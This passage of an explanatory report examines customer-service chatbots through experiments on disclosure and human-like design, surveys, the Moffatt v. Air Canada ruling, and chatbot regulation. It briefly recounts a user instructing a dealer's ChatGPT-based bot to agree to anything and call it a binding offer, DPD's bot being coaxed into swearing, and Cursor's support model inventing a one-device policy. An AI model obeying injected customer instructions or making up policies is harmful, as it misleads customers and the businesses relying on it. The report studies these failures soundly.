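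How long callers stayed on the line depended on what they wanted. Telemarketers lasted about 12 minutes in the published sample and scammers about 7, according to Kaspersky's *Hello, this is Lenny!*, a report on a talk by two of the researchers. Fake technical-support callers did worst. They all hung up without a proper goodbye, and a fifth of them swore. Sahin and colleagues think this was probably because Lenny never did what the callers asked. A salesperson can talk for ten minutes to someone who only agrees, but a caller who needs the other person to follow instructions soon notices that nothing is happening.

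### Google Duplex

In May 2018 Google presented Duplex, a system that telephones businesses to make bookings for a customer. In one of the recordings Google played, the system books a haircut, and the salon employee gives no sign of suspecting a machine. The voice sometimes hesitates with an "um", as Lenny's does. Duplex used a neural network trained on telephone conversations, and it could handle interruptions and unexpected answers that a scripted bot could not.

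Leviathan and Matias, the Google engineers who announced Duplex, wrote that it could converse naturally only in closed domains narrow enough to explore thoroughly, such as restaurant reservations and hair appointments. If a booking was too complicated, the system passed it to a human operator. In 2019 Google told The New York Times that people started about 25% of Duplex's calls and stepped into about 15% of the rest, so the system handled about 64% of calls alone.

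Duplex is the only one of these systems that both passed for a person and completed a task for someone. The person who answered made that easier, because salon employees take bookings all day, expect a service, a day and a time, and prompt the caller for whatever is missing. After critics complained that the caller in the recordings never said it was a machine, Google promised that Duplex would identify itself. Other researchers have run experiments to measure how this kind of disclosure affects buying.

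Language models can now pass for human without a role that excuses their mistakes. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program side by side, then said which was the person. The judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to play a particular kind of character, 73% of the time, and ELIZA 23% of the time.

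### When the customer chooses the subject

ELIZA, PARRY, Lenny and Duplex all held conversations in which the other person would say only a limited range of things. ELIZA's visitors had agreed to act as patients, and PARRY's interviewers were carrying out a diagnostic interview. The telemarketers who called Lenny had scripts, and the salon employee Duplex called was booking appointments. Jurafsky and Martin observe that most chatbots built to pass Turing's test use a domain like ELIZA's, where the program can plausibly know almost nothing.

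A company can't choose its customers' problems in this way. Many of AT&T's customer-care callers wanted something that wasn't on the list, or several things at once. A service bot also has no role that would excuse its ignorance. If a customer asks where order 4417 is and the bot replies "Tell me more about your order," the customer won't assume that the shop has a deeper purpose in asking, because the shop is supposed to know. The customer can also check the bot's answer against whether the parcel arrives.

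Customers still try to make sense of what a bot asks them, and this can do harm. The AT&T caller who asked about a bill and got an unwanted telephone call had supplied the numbers the system asked for. Some of the BT callers who said yes to the wrong service may have assumed, like the patient who hears "Tell me about boats", that there was a good reason for the question. Brianna wasted only her employer's time when she took a recorded "yes" as an answer, but an equally cooperative customer can end up with the wrong transaction.

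A service bot can make better use of people's willingness to repeat themselves if it processes what they say. Lenny's complaint about his hearing is a crude version of the short "What was that?" that callers preferred in the experiments Cohen and colleagues summarised. Telemarketers who heard the complaint often cut their request down to its main point, and a shorter request should be easier for a bot to match to an intent. On the telephone, the exaggerated speech of people repeating themselves may be harder to recognise, which would cancel part of this gain.

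It's unclear whether a service bot gains anything by passing for a person. BT's greeting told callers they had reached an automatic operator, and most still made a request. Anna's early attempt to impersonate a person attracted teasing and sexual questions. A human manner also encourages people to talk as they would to a person, and scripts handle that kind of speech worst, as Joe Corr observed of messaging bots.

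## Experiments and surveys on how customers react

A company can test whether its bot should sound human or announce that it's a machine by trying each version on different customers and comparing what they do. Researchers have run such experiments with companies' real customers and with paid participants who imagined a problem. The bots ranged from working sales systems to mock-ups with drop-down menus. Survey firms have also asked thousands of people what they think of bots, but the answers don't always match how people behave in the experiments.

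### Telling people that the caller is a machine

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company in Asia to receive a sales call from a bot or an employee. The calls were highly structured, so customers had little chance to take the conversation off course. When the bot didn't identify itself, it sold as much as proficient employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it said at the start that it was a bot, purchases were about 80% lower.

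Together, these two results imply that for every 10 sales inexperienced employees make, the undisclosed bot makes 40 from the same number of calls and the disclosed bot makes about 8. The disclosed bot therefore still sold roughly as much as an inexperienced employee.

Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They rated the bot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, which Luo and colleagues attributed to prejudice, since the bot was just as competent either way. Customers with more experience of AI reacted less strongly. Disclosing later in the call also reduced the damage, but by then the sales pitch has had much of its effect on someone who may think they're talking to a person.

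Xu, Dai and Yan (2025), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, tested identity disclosure together with a more human way of speaking. They randomly assigned 11,000 drivers on a Chinese truck-sharing platform to different versions of a call offering them a load. The sample calls in their appendix follow nearly the same order each time and repeat whole sentences word for word. Drivers who ask about money hear that "someone will discuss the price with you later". The calls date from 2022 or earlier, so the bot appears to be scripted.

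Roughly 85% of drivers responded to the plain version, and 35% said they were willing to take the order. The table shows changes from those figures in percentage points.

| Version of the call | Responded | Willing to take the order |
|---|---|---|
| Says at the start that it's AI | −11.1 | +0.8 (could be chance) |
| Adds interjections such as "well" and "super" | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| Adds fillers such as "that, uh" | +7.3 | +19.7 |
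| Adds both | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Adds both and says it's AI | +1.8 (could be chance) | +15.0 |

Telling drivers they were dealing with a bot reduced the number who responded but not the number willing to take the load. It may mostly have put off drivers who would have refused anyway. The drop in responses was also smaller when the bot hesitated like a person, about 5.5 points instead of 11.

The disclosure in these calls was rather weak. In the sample calls, the bot introduces itself as AI customer service and then, in the next sentence, as the dispatcher, so some drivers may have concluded that a person had taken over. Willingness also means only what a driver said on the phone, before anyone had mentioned a price.

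The penalty was probably much larger in the sales experiment because the listeners had less to gain. A truck driver with an empty truck wants the load, whoever is calling. Someone who gets a sales call has little reason to stay on the line, and hanging up on a machine is easier than hanging up on a person. Neither experiment involved people who had contacted a company for help, so the 80% figure is weak evidence of how a customer with a broken router would react, since that customer would still need an answer after hanging up.

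Using a language model might not change these results much, because people reacted to the announcement before they had seen what the bot could do. Familiarity with AI might matter more, since customers who had experience with it minded less.

### Names, jokes and typing delays

Schanke, Burtch and Ray (2020), in *Estimating the Impact of 'Humanizing' Customer Service Chatbots*, worked with an American shop that buys and sells used women's clothing. The Messenger bot asked customers what they wanted to sell, made a cash offer and, if they accepted, collected their details and produced a shipping label. It was a scripted bot that ran on Google's Dialogflow, with hand-written rules for each step.

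Each customer got a random combination of human touches, between none and all three. The first was a human name, casual language and the signs Messenger shows when a person is reading or typing. The second was a delay that matched a typing speed of 70 words per minute, and the third was a joke before the offer. Of the 323 customers, about 8% went through with the sale. The rate was 2.6% with no human touches and 10.8 percentage points higher with all three.

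The apparent fivefold increase compares roughly one sale with five, in groups of about 40 customers each. The result for customers who got two of the three touches could have been due to chance. A second experiment with 546 customers tested only the name bundle and found an increase of about 5 points, which just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The name bundle also changed the bot's opening from "Hello I am an automated service bot" to an introduction as Teddy, without saying it was automated. Luo and colleagues' bot lost most of its sales when it made that disclosure, so some of the 5 points may come from hiding that Teddy was a bot and not from friendliness.

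Schanke and colleagues also varied the offer at random around the shop's usual $3.50 per item. Customers of the plain bot didn't respond measurably to a better offer. When the bot had all three human touches, each extra dollar raised the chance of a sale by about 15 percentage points. The researchers think that people start to judge fairness, or to bargain, when an offer seems to come from a person. They estimate that an offer about 52 cents below average cancels the whole benefit of the human touches.

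Human touches also seem to make people more willing to do the bot a favour. In an online experiment set in a bank's chat window, 153 German participants asked a bot whether their debit card would work in the United States. The bot was also scripted, using IBM's software to choose among prepared answers. After answering, the bot asked them to fill in a questionnaire lasting five to seven minutes. The odds of agreeing were about four times as high when the bot had a name, made small talk and showed empathy. If 40% of people would agree to the plain bot's request, about 73% would agree to the friendly one's.

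The same experiment tested the foot-in-the-door technique, asking for something small before asking for something bigger. Participants who had first given the bot a star rating had 2.5 times the odds of agreeing to the questionnaire. But the researchers had removed 22 people who refused to give the rating, and people who refuse a small favour are likely to refuse a big one. If each group began with 89 people, 40% of whom would have filled in the questionnaire anyway, removing 22 people who would have refused it from one group would raise that group's rate to about 53% without persuading anyone.

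### Human-like bots and angry customers

In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) analysed 461,689 chats between a European phone company's customers and a bot with a name, a female cartoon face and a page listing its likes and dislikes. Among customers who used angry words, those who addressed the bot by name gave it lower ratings, but using the name made no difference among customers who showed no anger.

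This is weak evidence for the effect of a human-like design, because everyone met the same bot. The researchers therefore had to treat a customer's use of the bot's name as a sign that the customer thought of it as a person, but a furious customer who types "thanks a lot" followed by the bot's name is probably being sarcastic. The result was also barely statistically significant.

Crolic and colleagues ran four experiments in which paid online participants read a story about a camera purchase and then used a simulated chat. Participants typed a description of the problem and chose most of their later answers from drop-down menus. Half dealt with "the Automated Customer Service Center" and half with "Jamie", which had a face and used "I". Both bots gave the same service. The table shows average satisfaction, out of five stars, for the first experiment and a companion version with a sad story.

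| Story the participants read | Automated Center | Jamie |
|---|---|---|
| Annoying story, written to cause anger | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Neutral story | 3.16 | 3.44 (could be chance) |
| Sad story | 1.90 | 2.53 |

Angry participants rated the human-like version half a star lower, and sad participants rated it more than half a star higher. In a pretest of the stories, though, people had rated their likely anger at 5.5 out of 7 for the neutral story and 6.1 for the annoying one. The "neutral" story was about a broken camera that couldn't be replaced before the participant's holiday, so the experiment compared two degrees of annoyance.

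Another experiment tested why Jamie did worse. Before the chat, participants expected more help from Jamie (5.5 out of 7) than from the Center (4.9), but afterwards they rated the help about equally, at 3.9 and 4.1. Jamie therefore fell further short of expectations, and angry participants were less willing to buy from the company after dealing with Jamie. The test of whether disappointment mattered more to angry people than to calm ones wasn't statistically significant, so this part of the explanation is less certain.

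Solving the customer's problem removed the damage. When the chat confirmed that the camera had the right feature and would arrive in time, angry participants rated the company about the same whichever bot they had used. Warning customers that the bot was "just a bot" and asking them "please don't get your hopes too high" also removed the damage. The warning lowered expectations of Jamie to the level of the Center.

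Telling customers that they are dealing with a bot can reduce sales on a cold call, but it could help a company when a customer has a complaint. In both cases it lowers expectations, which makes selling harder but gives a complaints bot expectations it can more easily meet.

Because the chats were simulated, the participants had not lost money or a holiday, and real anger might have a larger or different effect. Most of the chats also ended with a promise that an employee would get in touch. Language-model agents could change the result in either direction. They sound more human than Jamie, which should raise expectations further, but if they solve more problems, fewer customers will be disappointed.

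### Telling customers about the staff behind the bot

Laws such as California's 2018 "BOT bill" press companies to disclose when a customer is talking to a bot, but some bots rely on employees whom customers are never told about. Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023), in *More Than a Bot?*, studied 8,966 customers of a phone company over two weeks in 2019. All of them chatted with "Lisa", which introduced itself as an automated chatbot. Lisa sent a prepared reply if its software was more than 95% confident about the customer's intent. Otherwise an employee approved or edited a suggested reply, or wrote a new one. Employees stepped in during 61% of chats.

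Some customers got a notice at the start that "my human colleague will read your message" if Lisa didn't know the answer. Some got a similar notice when an employee took over, and the rest were told only that Lisa was looking for an answer. Customers who knew about the employees wrote longer messages with more complex and grammatically complete sentences. The notice at the start had the stronger effect. A follow-up experiment suggested that customers wanted to make a good impression on whoever might read their messages.

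Greater politeness made more work for the staff, because Lisa's software handled fewer of the longer messages by itself. This fits Joe Corr's complaint about bots with a chatty opening.

Of the findings in these experiments, this one probably depends most on the bot being scripted. A classifier with a fixed list of intents handles "cancel contract" better than a polite paragraph about moving house. A language model can use the extra detail, so the same notice might give it better information and reduce the employees' work. The social part of the finding, that people write differently when a person might be reading, should still hold.

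Gnewuch and colleagues cite earlier research in which customers liked asking a bot questions they feared were naive, because they didn't feel judged. Bots lose this advantage when customers know a person might be listening, so a customer who keeps forgetting how to top up their phone may prefer Lisa with no person involved.

### After a misunderstanding

*Resilient Chatbots* (Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues, 2019) compared people's preferences among ways a bot can recover from a misunderstanding. According to Voiceflow, which sells tools for building bots, people most preferred a bot that offered options based on what they had just said.

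A scripted bot can do this easily. For the customer with the roaming charge, the classifier's top two guesses were "dispute a charge" and "explain a charge". If the bot offers both as buttons, the right one will usually be on screen, and the customer can correct a wrong guess with one tap. Buttons can't help with a request that isn't on the list, like the one about the humming mast.

The telephone callers that Cohen and colleagues described preferred a quick "What was that?" when the system failed to understand them, perhaps because speech recognisers often fail by mishearing, in which case repeating the same words can work. A typed message arrives intact, so sending it again gets the same result. The customer has to rephrase it, and a list of options shows which words the bot recognises.

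The repairs people prefer in these findings aren't necessarily the ones that get the most customers to the right answer. For example, a well-worded apology could make people more patient with a bot that still can't help.

Language models can also fail by giving a bad answer to a question they understood. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) compared rote, empathic and explanatory apologies from a language-model chatbot. In one of its examples, a girl interested in engineering asks whether the bot would have made the same suggestions to a boy. A list of options can't repair this failure, because the bot had already understood her. Scripted bots seldom needed to apologize for this sort of mistake, because someone had approved their suggestions beforehand.

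### Reluctance to start with a bot

Many customers avoid the bot altogether. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, studied this choice in online experiments where participants had something to gain or lose. People used the bot more when it performed better, but still less often than they would have if they had only wanted to save time.

Suppose a bot takes 2 minutes and solves 60% of problems, and the wait for an employee is 10 minutes whether or not the customer has tried the bot. Starting with the bot takes 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 6 minutes on average, which saves 4 minutes. The bot would save time on average if it solved any more than 20% of problems, because 2 minutes is 20% of the wait. But 40 customers in 100 will spend 12 minutes and feel that they wasted the first two.

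*Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, a version of the same research, calls this reluctance "gatekeeper aversion". A gatekeeper is any first stage that may fail and pass the customer on to an expert, so a junior clerk who can answer only simple questions is also one. Distrust of algorithms added to the reluctance. People were also less willing to start with the bot when more was at stake.

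People are averse to the order of the stages, so it shouldn't matter whether the first stage is a decision tree or a language model. A better model would raise the 60%, and the experiments suggest that people would notice, but many would still go straight to the queue.

Kagan and colleagues suggest remedies that are cheaper than improving the bot. A company can tell customers which questions suit the bot and stress how fast and reliable it is. It can also give customers the bot couldn't help quicker access to an employee. In the example above, if these customers waited 5 minutes instead of 10, the worst case would be 7 minutes, so trying the bot first would be faster for everyone, including those it couldn't help. The company would need enough staff to do this without making the other queue longer.

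### What customers tell survey companies

Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 business customers and consumers in February and March 2026, and only 27% said they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human* (Davison, 2026) reports that 50% of the same respondents said companies that used generative AI were easier to deal with, and 87% called it essential that such companies offer a way to reach a person. Those unwilling to deal with AI most often said that being able to switch to an employee might change their minds.

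The 50% and 87% figures are compatible, because someone can like paying a bill through an AI assistant and still want a clerk available when the bill is wrong. The 87% figure doesn't show how much people would give up for that option, though, because survey respondents gave up nothing by asking for it. A real customer may have to choose between using the bot now and waiting forty minutes for a person.

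*Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 49% of respondents said they would have used a chatbot if the company had provided one, but only 7% had used one in their most recent contact with a company. Gartner analyst Eric Keller attributes the gap to past experiences with bots that misunderstood people or made it harder to reach an employee.

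That's plausible, but the two percentages don't prove it. The 49% is about what people would do if a chatbot were available, while the 7% includes people whose company didn't have one. If a quarter of the companies had a chatbot and 49% of their customers had used it, the total would be 12%, leaving a gap of 5 points to explain instead of 42.

Gartner also found that customers were about three times as likely to have used an outside tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini as the company's own chatbot. Many people who avoid company bots therefore still use AI. They might prefer an outside tool partly because they don't have to get past it to reach an employee, but it can't see their account, so they may still have to call.

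*Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the other 2026 poll, a survey of 1,001 American adults by Parloa, which sells AI agents for customer service. More than half said they had tried to get around a chatbot, and 44% of those had shouted "human" or "person" down the phone, which is at least 22% of everyone asked. More than half would give an automated system no more than three minutes. Only 14% trusted AI with a complex request.

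Parloa gains if companies believe that customers hate existing bots and would welcome better ones, and the poll supports both beliefs. About 85% of respondents said they would be likely to accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. Few of them can have used such a system, and hardly anyone would object to the idea of one. The headline complaint, a bot that doesn't understand, was the top frustration for 25.9%, ahead of long waits at 22.8%, but a 3-point gap in a sample of 1,001 could easily be chance.

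The poll's figures show how Americans feel about automated service in general, most of which they remember from older systems. The figures don't separate those systems from language-model agents, and callers often can't tell which they have reached. Someone who shouts "human" may be talking to a keypad menu with speech recognition from 2008 or to a language-model agent installed last month.

### Why the answers and the behaviour differ

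Surveys record opinions only about the bots that people noticed. The customers who bought from Luo and colleagues' undisclosed bot would presumably have reported a good call with a salesperson. People notice a bot most easily when it fails, so they probably remember bad bots disproportionately, even if most automated calls went well.

The reverse also happens. Before their experiment on Lisa, Gnewuch and colleagues showed people videos of a staged chat and asked whether a human had been involved. Those who saw the version with no notice about employees gave an average answer of 1.5 on a scale of 1 to 7. If an employee solves the customer's problem in such a chat, the customer may credit the bot, and the chat would be recorded in a survey as a good experience with automation.

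Ratings left in the chat window are biased. Only 7.5% of the sessions that Crolic and colleagues analysed had a rating, and the average was 2.2 stars out of 5. Customers who had exchanged more messages with the bot were more likely to leave a rating, while angrier customers were slightly less likely to. A company that relies only on these ratings will therefore hear too little from its angriest customers. The bank experiment suggests that a friendly bot also persuades more people to leave feedback. If so, its ratings will come from a different mix of customers than a plain bot's, and comparing the two averages could be misleading.

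The experiments measure behaviour or reactions under controlled conditions, but usually for one contact, and none of them followed customers to their next problem. Gartner's 27% concerns that later choice, but it is only people's prediction of their own behaviour. Someone who says they will never use a bot again may still do so when the phone line is closed. A company could check by counting how many customers return to its bot after a failed chat.

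Surveys and experiments also seem to give conflicting results about employees as a backup for bots. In Gartner's survey, people want a person to be available if the AI fails. In the experiments by Kagan and colleagues, the prospect of being passed on to a second stage is part of what puts people off. The results differ because the alternatives differ. A bot backed by an employee is clearly better than one that can't pass customers to a person, but it adds a step that may be wasted when customers could go straight to an employee, and many people would rather join the queue.

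## Court cases, public failures and rules

Court decisions determine who has to pay when a customer-service bot fails a customer. The best known concerns an airline that refused to honor an answer on its own website.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, while looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the lower prices the airline offers after a death in the family. The bot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), quotes the bot's answer from a screenshot Moffatt had kept.

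Moffatt paid 794.98 Canadian dollars to fly out and later $845.38 to fly home. An employee said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way, and there is no evidence that the employee mentioned when Moffatt had to apply. Moffatt applied on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the bot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the bot. The airline still refused the refund, so Moffatt took the case to the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

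Air Canada argued that Moffatt hadn't followed the proper procedure and could have found the correct rule on the linked page. It also relied on its tariff (the published terms of its tickets) and denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot.

The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which means causing a loss by carelessly giving someone wrong information. Moffatt had to show that each of five things was more likely than not true.

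| What Moffatt had to show | What Rivers found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care | It did, because it was selling Moffatt a service |
| The statement was untrue or misleading | The airline's own web page contradicted it |
| The airline had been careless | It hadn't taken reasonable care to make the bot accurate |
| Moffatt's reliance was reasonable | A customer has no reason to trust one part of a website over another |
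| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute at full fare |

Air Canada never explained why it shouldn't be responsible for what its representatives said. Taken literally, its argument would also excuse it for anything its telephone staff told customers. Rivers called it "a remarkable submission" and wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity". People often repeat the phrase about a separate entity as the airline's own claim, but it is Rivers's paraphrase. Rivers considered the chatbot part of the website and the airline responsible for everything on it, whether it came from a fixed page or a bot.

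Air Canada's argument about its tariff failed because the airline described the terms without producing them. Another company with similar terms could do better by submitting them as evidence.

Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02. The damages are $20 too low because the decision contains two $10 errors. It gives the total for the two tickets as $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36, and the outward flight at the bereavement fare as $474.23 instead of $464.23. Rivers also changed a subtraction that Moffatt had done correctly.

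### What kind of bot it was

The decision doesn't show that the chatbot hallucinated, although people often cite the case as an example of hallucination. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and Rivers didn't need to find out.

The bot probably followed a script, though the evidence doesn't rule out a language model. Moffatt used it nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the airline's promise to update it sounds like a plan to correct stored text. Most likely, somebody had written the reply badly or had not changed it when the policy changed, as with a telephone prompt that still gives a 60-day limit after the company has cut it to 30.

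If the reply was stored text, everyone who asked the same question would have received it until someone edited it. Only one of those customers is known to have obtained a decision, and that customer had a screenshot and was willing to pursue an airline for fifteen months over a few hundred dollars. Published cases are therefore almost useless for estimating how often bots give customers wrong information.

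The type of bot made no difference to Moffatt's claim, but it might in another case. Rivers remarked that Air Canada was responsible for its whole website, but applied a narrower legal test, which was whether the airline had taken reasonable care. Air Canada offered no evidence that it had. A company with a scripted bot would struggle to defend a false reply, because an employee could have checked it against the policy before any customer saw it. A company with a language-model agent could argue that it had tested the agent thoroughly and that the error was rare. The customer could answer that it was careless to let an unpredictable system describe the refund rules at all. The tribunal didn't have to choose between these arguments, and its decisions don't bind the courts.

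### Failures that need a language model

In December 2023 Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, started a chat with the ChatGPT-based bot of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealer. He told the bot to agree with anything the customer said and to call every reply a legally binding offer. He then said that he wanted a 2024 Tahoe SUV and that his budget was one dollar. The bot agreed and called its reply a legally binding offer. Bakke published the exchange. The dealer did not sell him the car.

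A scripted bot can't fail this way, because it uses a customer's words only to choose a branch or fill a slot and can't treat them as instructions. It might have quoted a dollar if the dealer's database held the wrong price, but that would have been the dealer's mistake. Bakke would have had a weak case under the test in *Moffatt*, because nobody could reasonably rely on a promise they had just dictated.

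In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, asked the British delivery company DPD's bot about a missing parcel. The bot could not find the parcel or give him a phone number for the staff. Frustrated, he asked it for a joke, then for a poem about a useless chatbot, and then persuaded it to swear. His screenshots spread widely. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the part of the chat that used AI.

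Beauchamp was harmed by the bot's failure to find his parcel or give him a telephone number, not by the swearing, which he had asked for. Although no scripted bot could have written the poem, scripted bots had been failing customers in those two ways for decades.

Cursor's mistake in April 2025 was more serious, because the customers weren't trying to provoke the bot. Some users of Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another, and one of them e-mailed support. A language model called "Sam" replied that this was expected under a policy limiting each subscription to one device, but no such policy existed. Other users read the answer online and announced that they were cancelling. Michael Truell, a Cursor founder, then wrote that customers could use as many machines as they liked, and that a change to login security had probably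 caused the trouble. The company refunded the customer and began labelling AI replies to support e-mails.

A scripted bot would have sent that customer a fallback message or the nearest stored article. It could have described a one-device policy only if somebody had written one down. An invented policy and an outdated one look the same to the customer, but the company has to fix them differently. An employee can correct an outdated script for everyone by finding the false sentence and deleting it. When a model invents a policy, somebody has to search the sent replies to learn who else received it, and the model may word its next invention differently.

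### The failures that don't make the news

Bakke and Beauchamp were both trying to make a bot misbehave, and their transcripts spread because they were funny. People rarely share recordings of a menu repeating its options, so public incidents make language models seem responsible for more of the trouble with automated service than they are.

Complaints to regulators give a better picture of routine failures. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes one from a New Yorker who would rather spend three hours in a hot car in standstill traffic than return a call from the pharmacy. Returning it meant yelling at an automated telephone system for more than four minutes to leave information that the pharmacy's staff had asked for. The customer would have been satisfied with voicemail. The complaint called the system AI, though it may have been an old speech menu.

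New York City's consumer agency, which received that complaint, also cites a 2023 Gartner survey of people who had used a chatbot. Returns and cancellations were resolved 58% of the time, and billing disputes only 17%. A return fits a form with an order number and a reason. A dispute is often more like the roaming charge with the added late fee, which the script had no branch for. Some of the 41-point gap must exist because disputes are harder to resolve, even for employees.

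| Failure | How it happens in a script | How it happens with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| False policy | Somebody wrote it, or nobody updated it | The model makes it up or repeats an outdated source |
| A promise the customer talked it into | Can't happen | The model follows the customer's instructions |
| Dead end | The request has no branch | The model lacks the tool or the authority to help |
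| No way to reach a person | The company didn't provide one | The company didn't provide one |

Legislators and regulators have mostly worked on the last two rows, and on whether customers know that they're talking to a machine.

### The federal bureau and the banks

In June 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that protects customers of banks and lenders, published *Chatbots in consumer finance* after its staff studied complaints about bank chatbots. According to PBS's *Customer service chatbots used by banks raises concerns for consumer watchdog* (2023), the bureau worried that banks would cut their service staff and move more and more routine tasks to AI.

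In 2022, 98 million people used a financial institution's chatbot, according to *Is Your AI Intelligent Enough?*, a summary by the law firm Katten. The summary gives this as 37% of the US population, but the country had over 330 million people, so 98 million is closer to 30%. The 37% probably refers to adults.

According to Katten, the bureau expected a bank's chatbot to give accurate answers, protect customers' data and never trap people in a "doom loop", a cycle of unhelpful replies with no way to reach an employee. It also expected the chatbot to recognise when customers are using a legal right, which is hard for a bot that matches messages to a list of intents. A customer who types "I didn't make this payment" may have started a legal deadline for the bank to investigate, even if the classifier files the message under "recent transactions".

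The report, which added no new duties, warned banks that existing consumer law already applied to what their chatbots did, whatever software produced the replies.

### New York City's proposal

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule on automated customer service on 20 October 2026. It would apply to any company doing business in the city. According to Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, it would cover every system in which technology does all or "substantially all" of the communicating. That includes telephone menus as well as AI chatbots, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*. A bank would have the same obligations for its old decision tree as for the language-model agent that replaced it.

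A company would have to tell customers at the start that they are dealing with a machine. It would also break the rule if it promised customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably sent people to menus that didn't address their problem, or gave them irrelevant or wrong information. A scripted bot gives the same false answer to everyone who asks the question, so an outdated script might meet the "repeatedly" requirement more easily than a single false answer made up by a language model.

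The rule doesn't strictly require a route to a person, but the city would presume that a company without one is breaking the rule unless the company proves otherwise. According to Brinsa, the city has in mind a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", that puts the customer in a queue and gives an estimated wait. If no employee is free or the queue is unreasonably long, the company could choose one of seven alternatives, including an e-mail address, a contact form, or a message with a stated reply time. The pharmacy's customer would get voicemail only if the pharmacy chose that option.

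At least once a year, companies would also have to count the number of automated contacts resolved without a transfer to an employee, and the number from customers who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. In the example of the two shops, the second count would reveal the bot that lets customers give up first, because it would include all 40 people who came back the next day. But 72 hours is too short for a billing dispute, because a customer who is told that her roaming charge is gone and finds it again on next month's bill would be counted as a new contact. The first count also depends on how a company decides that a contact was resolved, which Ingka never explained for Billie.

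Sundaram lists fines of $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each later one. These fines would be trivial for a phone company if a bad menu counted as one violation, but heavy if each caller trapped in it counted as a separate violation. Companies would also owe restitution to the customers they harmed.

One provision of the proposal reaches far beyond customer service. It would bar a company from defending itself against any violation of the laws the department enforces by saying that it had relied on a technology. In September the department and two other city agencies had already warned businesses that they are responsible for a deceptive statement even if a chatbot generated it. The provision would rule out Air Canada's argument in the department's own cases, but it wouldn't decide a private claim like Moffatt's, which rests on general negligence law.

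The department has a legal reason for writing a rule instead of suing companies. The city's consumer law forbids deceptive trade practices and "unconscionable" ones, which take gross advantage of the customer. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, says the department can't challenge an unconscionable practice until it has completed a lengthy rulemaking process. A bill introduced in the City Council on 12 November would let the department act faster.

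The rule was still a proposal when WilmerHale published its briefing on 17 November, two days before the public hearing. Samuel Levine, the department's commissioner, has said its start date depends on how many comments arrive, and that companies will then get time to adapt. The advocacy group Protect Borrowers welcomed the proposal in *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026). The proposal cites research the group carried out with a centre at Columbia Law School.

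### Other rules on bots and on reaching a person

New York City's administration calls its proposal the first of its kind in the country, though Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot 'doom loops' in New York*, wrote only that the city could be first. California will probably have such a rule sooner. From 1 January 2027, a business there must try to connect a customer stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or else call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

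*Telephone availability and answer standards; customer service center*, a New York State regulation for cable television companies that predates language models, lets an answering machine take calls after hours, but trained staff must respond to those calls on the next business day. Trained staff must also be available during business hours.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it asks | Does it cover scripted bots? |
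|---|---|---|---|
| California's 2018 bot law | In force since July 2019 | Don't hide that an online account is a bot in order to deceive people into a purchase | Yes |
| California's 15-minute duty | Starts 1 January 2027 | Try to reach a person in time, or call back | Applies to chatbots |
| New York City's proposal | Proposed, with a hearing set for 19 November | Disclosure, a route to a person, yearly counts | Yes, including keypad menus |
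| Spain's customer-service law | In force, with a year to adapt that ends in late December 2026 | Quick answers, and a person on request | Yes |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act (US Senate bill) | Introduced in July 2025; lapses in early January 2027 unless enacted | Disclosure of AI, and transfer to a person in the US on request | Aimed at AI |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applies since 2 August 2026 | People must know they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious | Only some |

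California's 2018 law defines a bot as an online account whose actions are all, or substantially all, not the work of a person, so it covers decision trees as well as language models. But it forbids hiding that an account is a bot only where someone intends to deceive people in order to sell them something or influence a vote. The law wouldn't have covered Luo and colleagues' undisclosed sales bot, because it worked by telephone. It probably doesn't cover Cursor's Sam either, because Sam was answering a support question.

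Spain passed its law in December 2025. It applies to large companies and to suppliers of basic services such as energy, water and telecommunications, which must normally answer 95% of calls within three minutes. A company may not use answering machines or similar means as its only customer service, and must put customers through to a person when they ask. These duties apply whatever software a company uses, so a Spanish phone company would still have to meet them if it replaced its menu with a language model.

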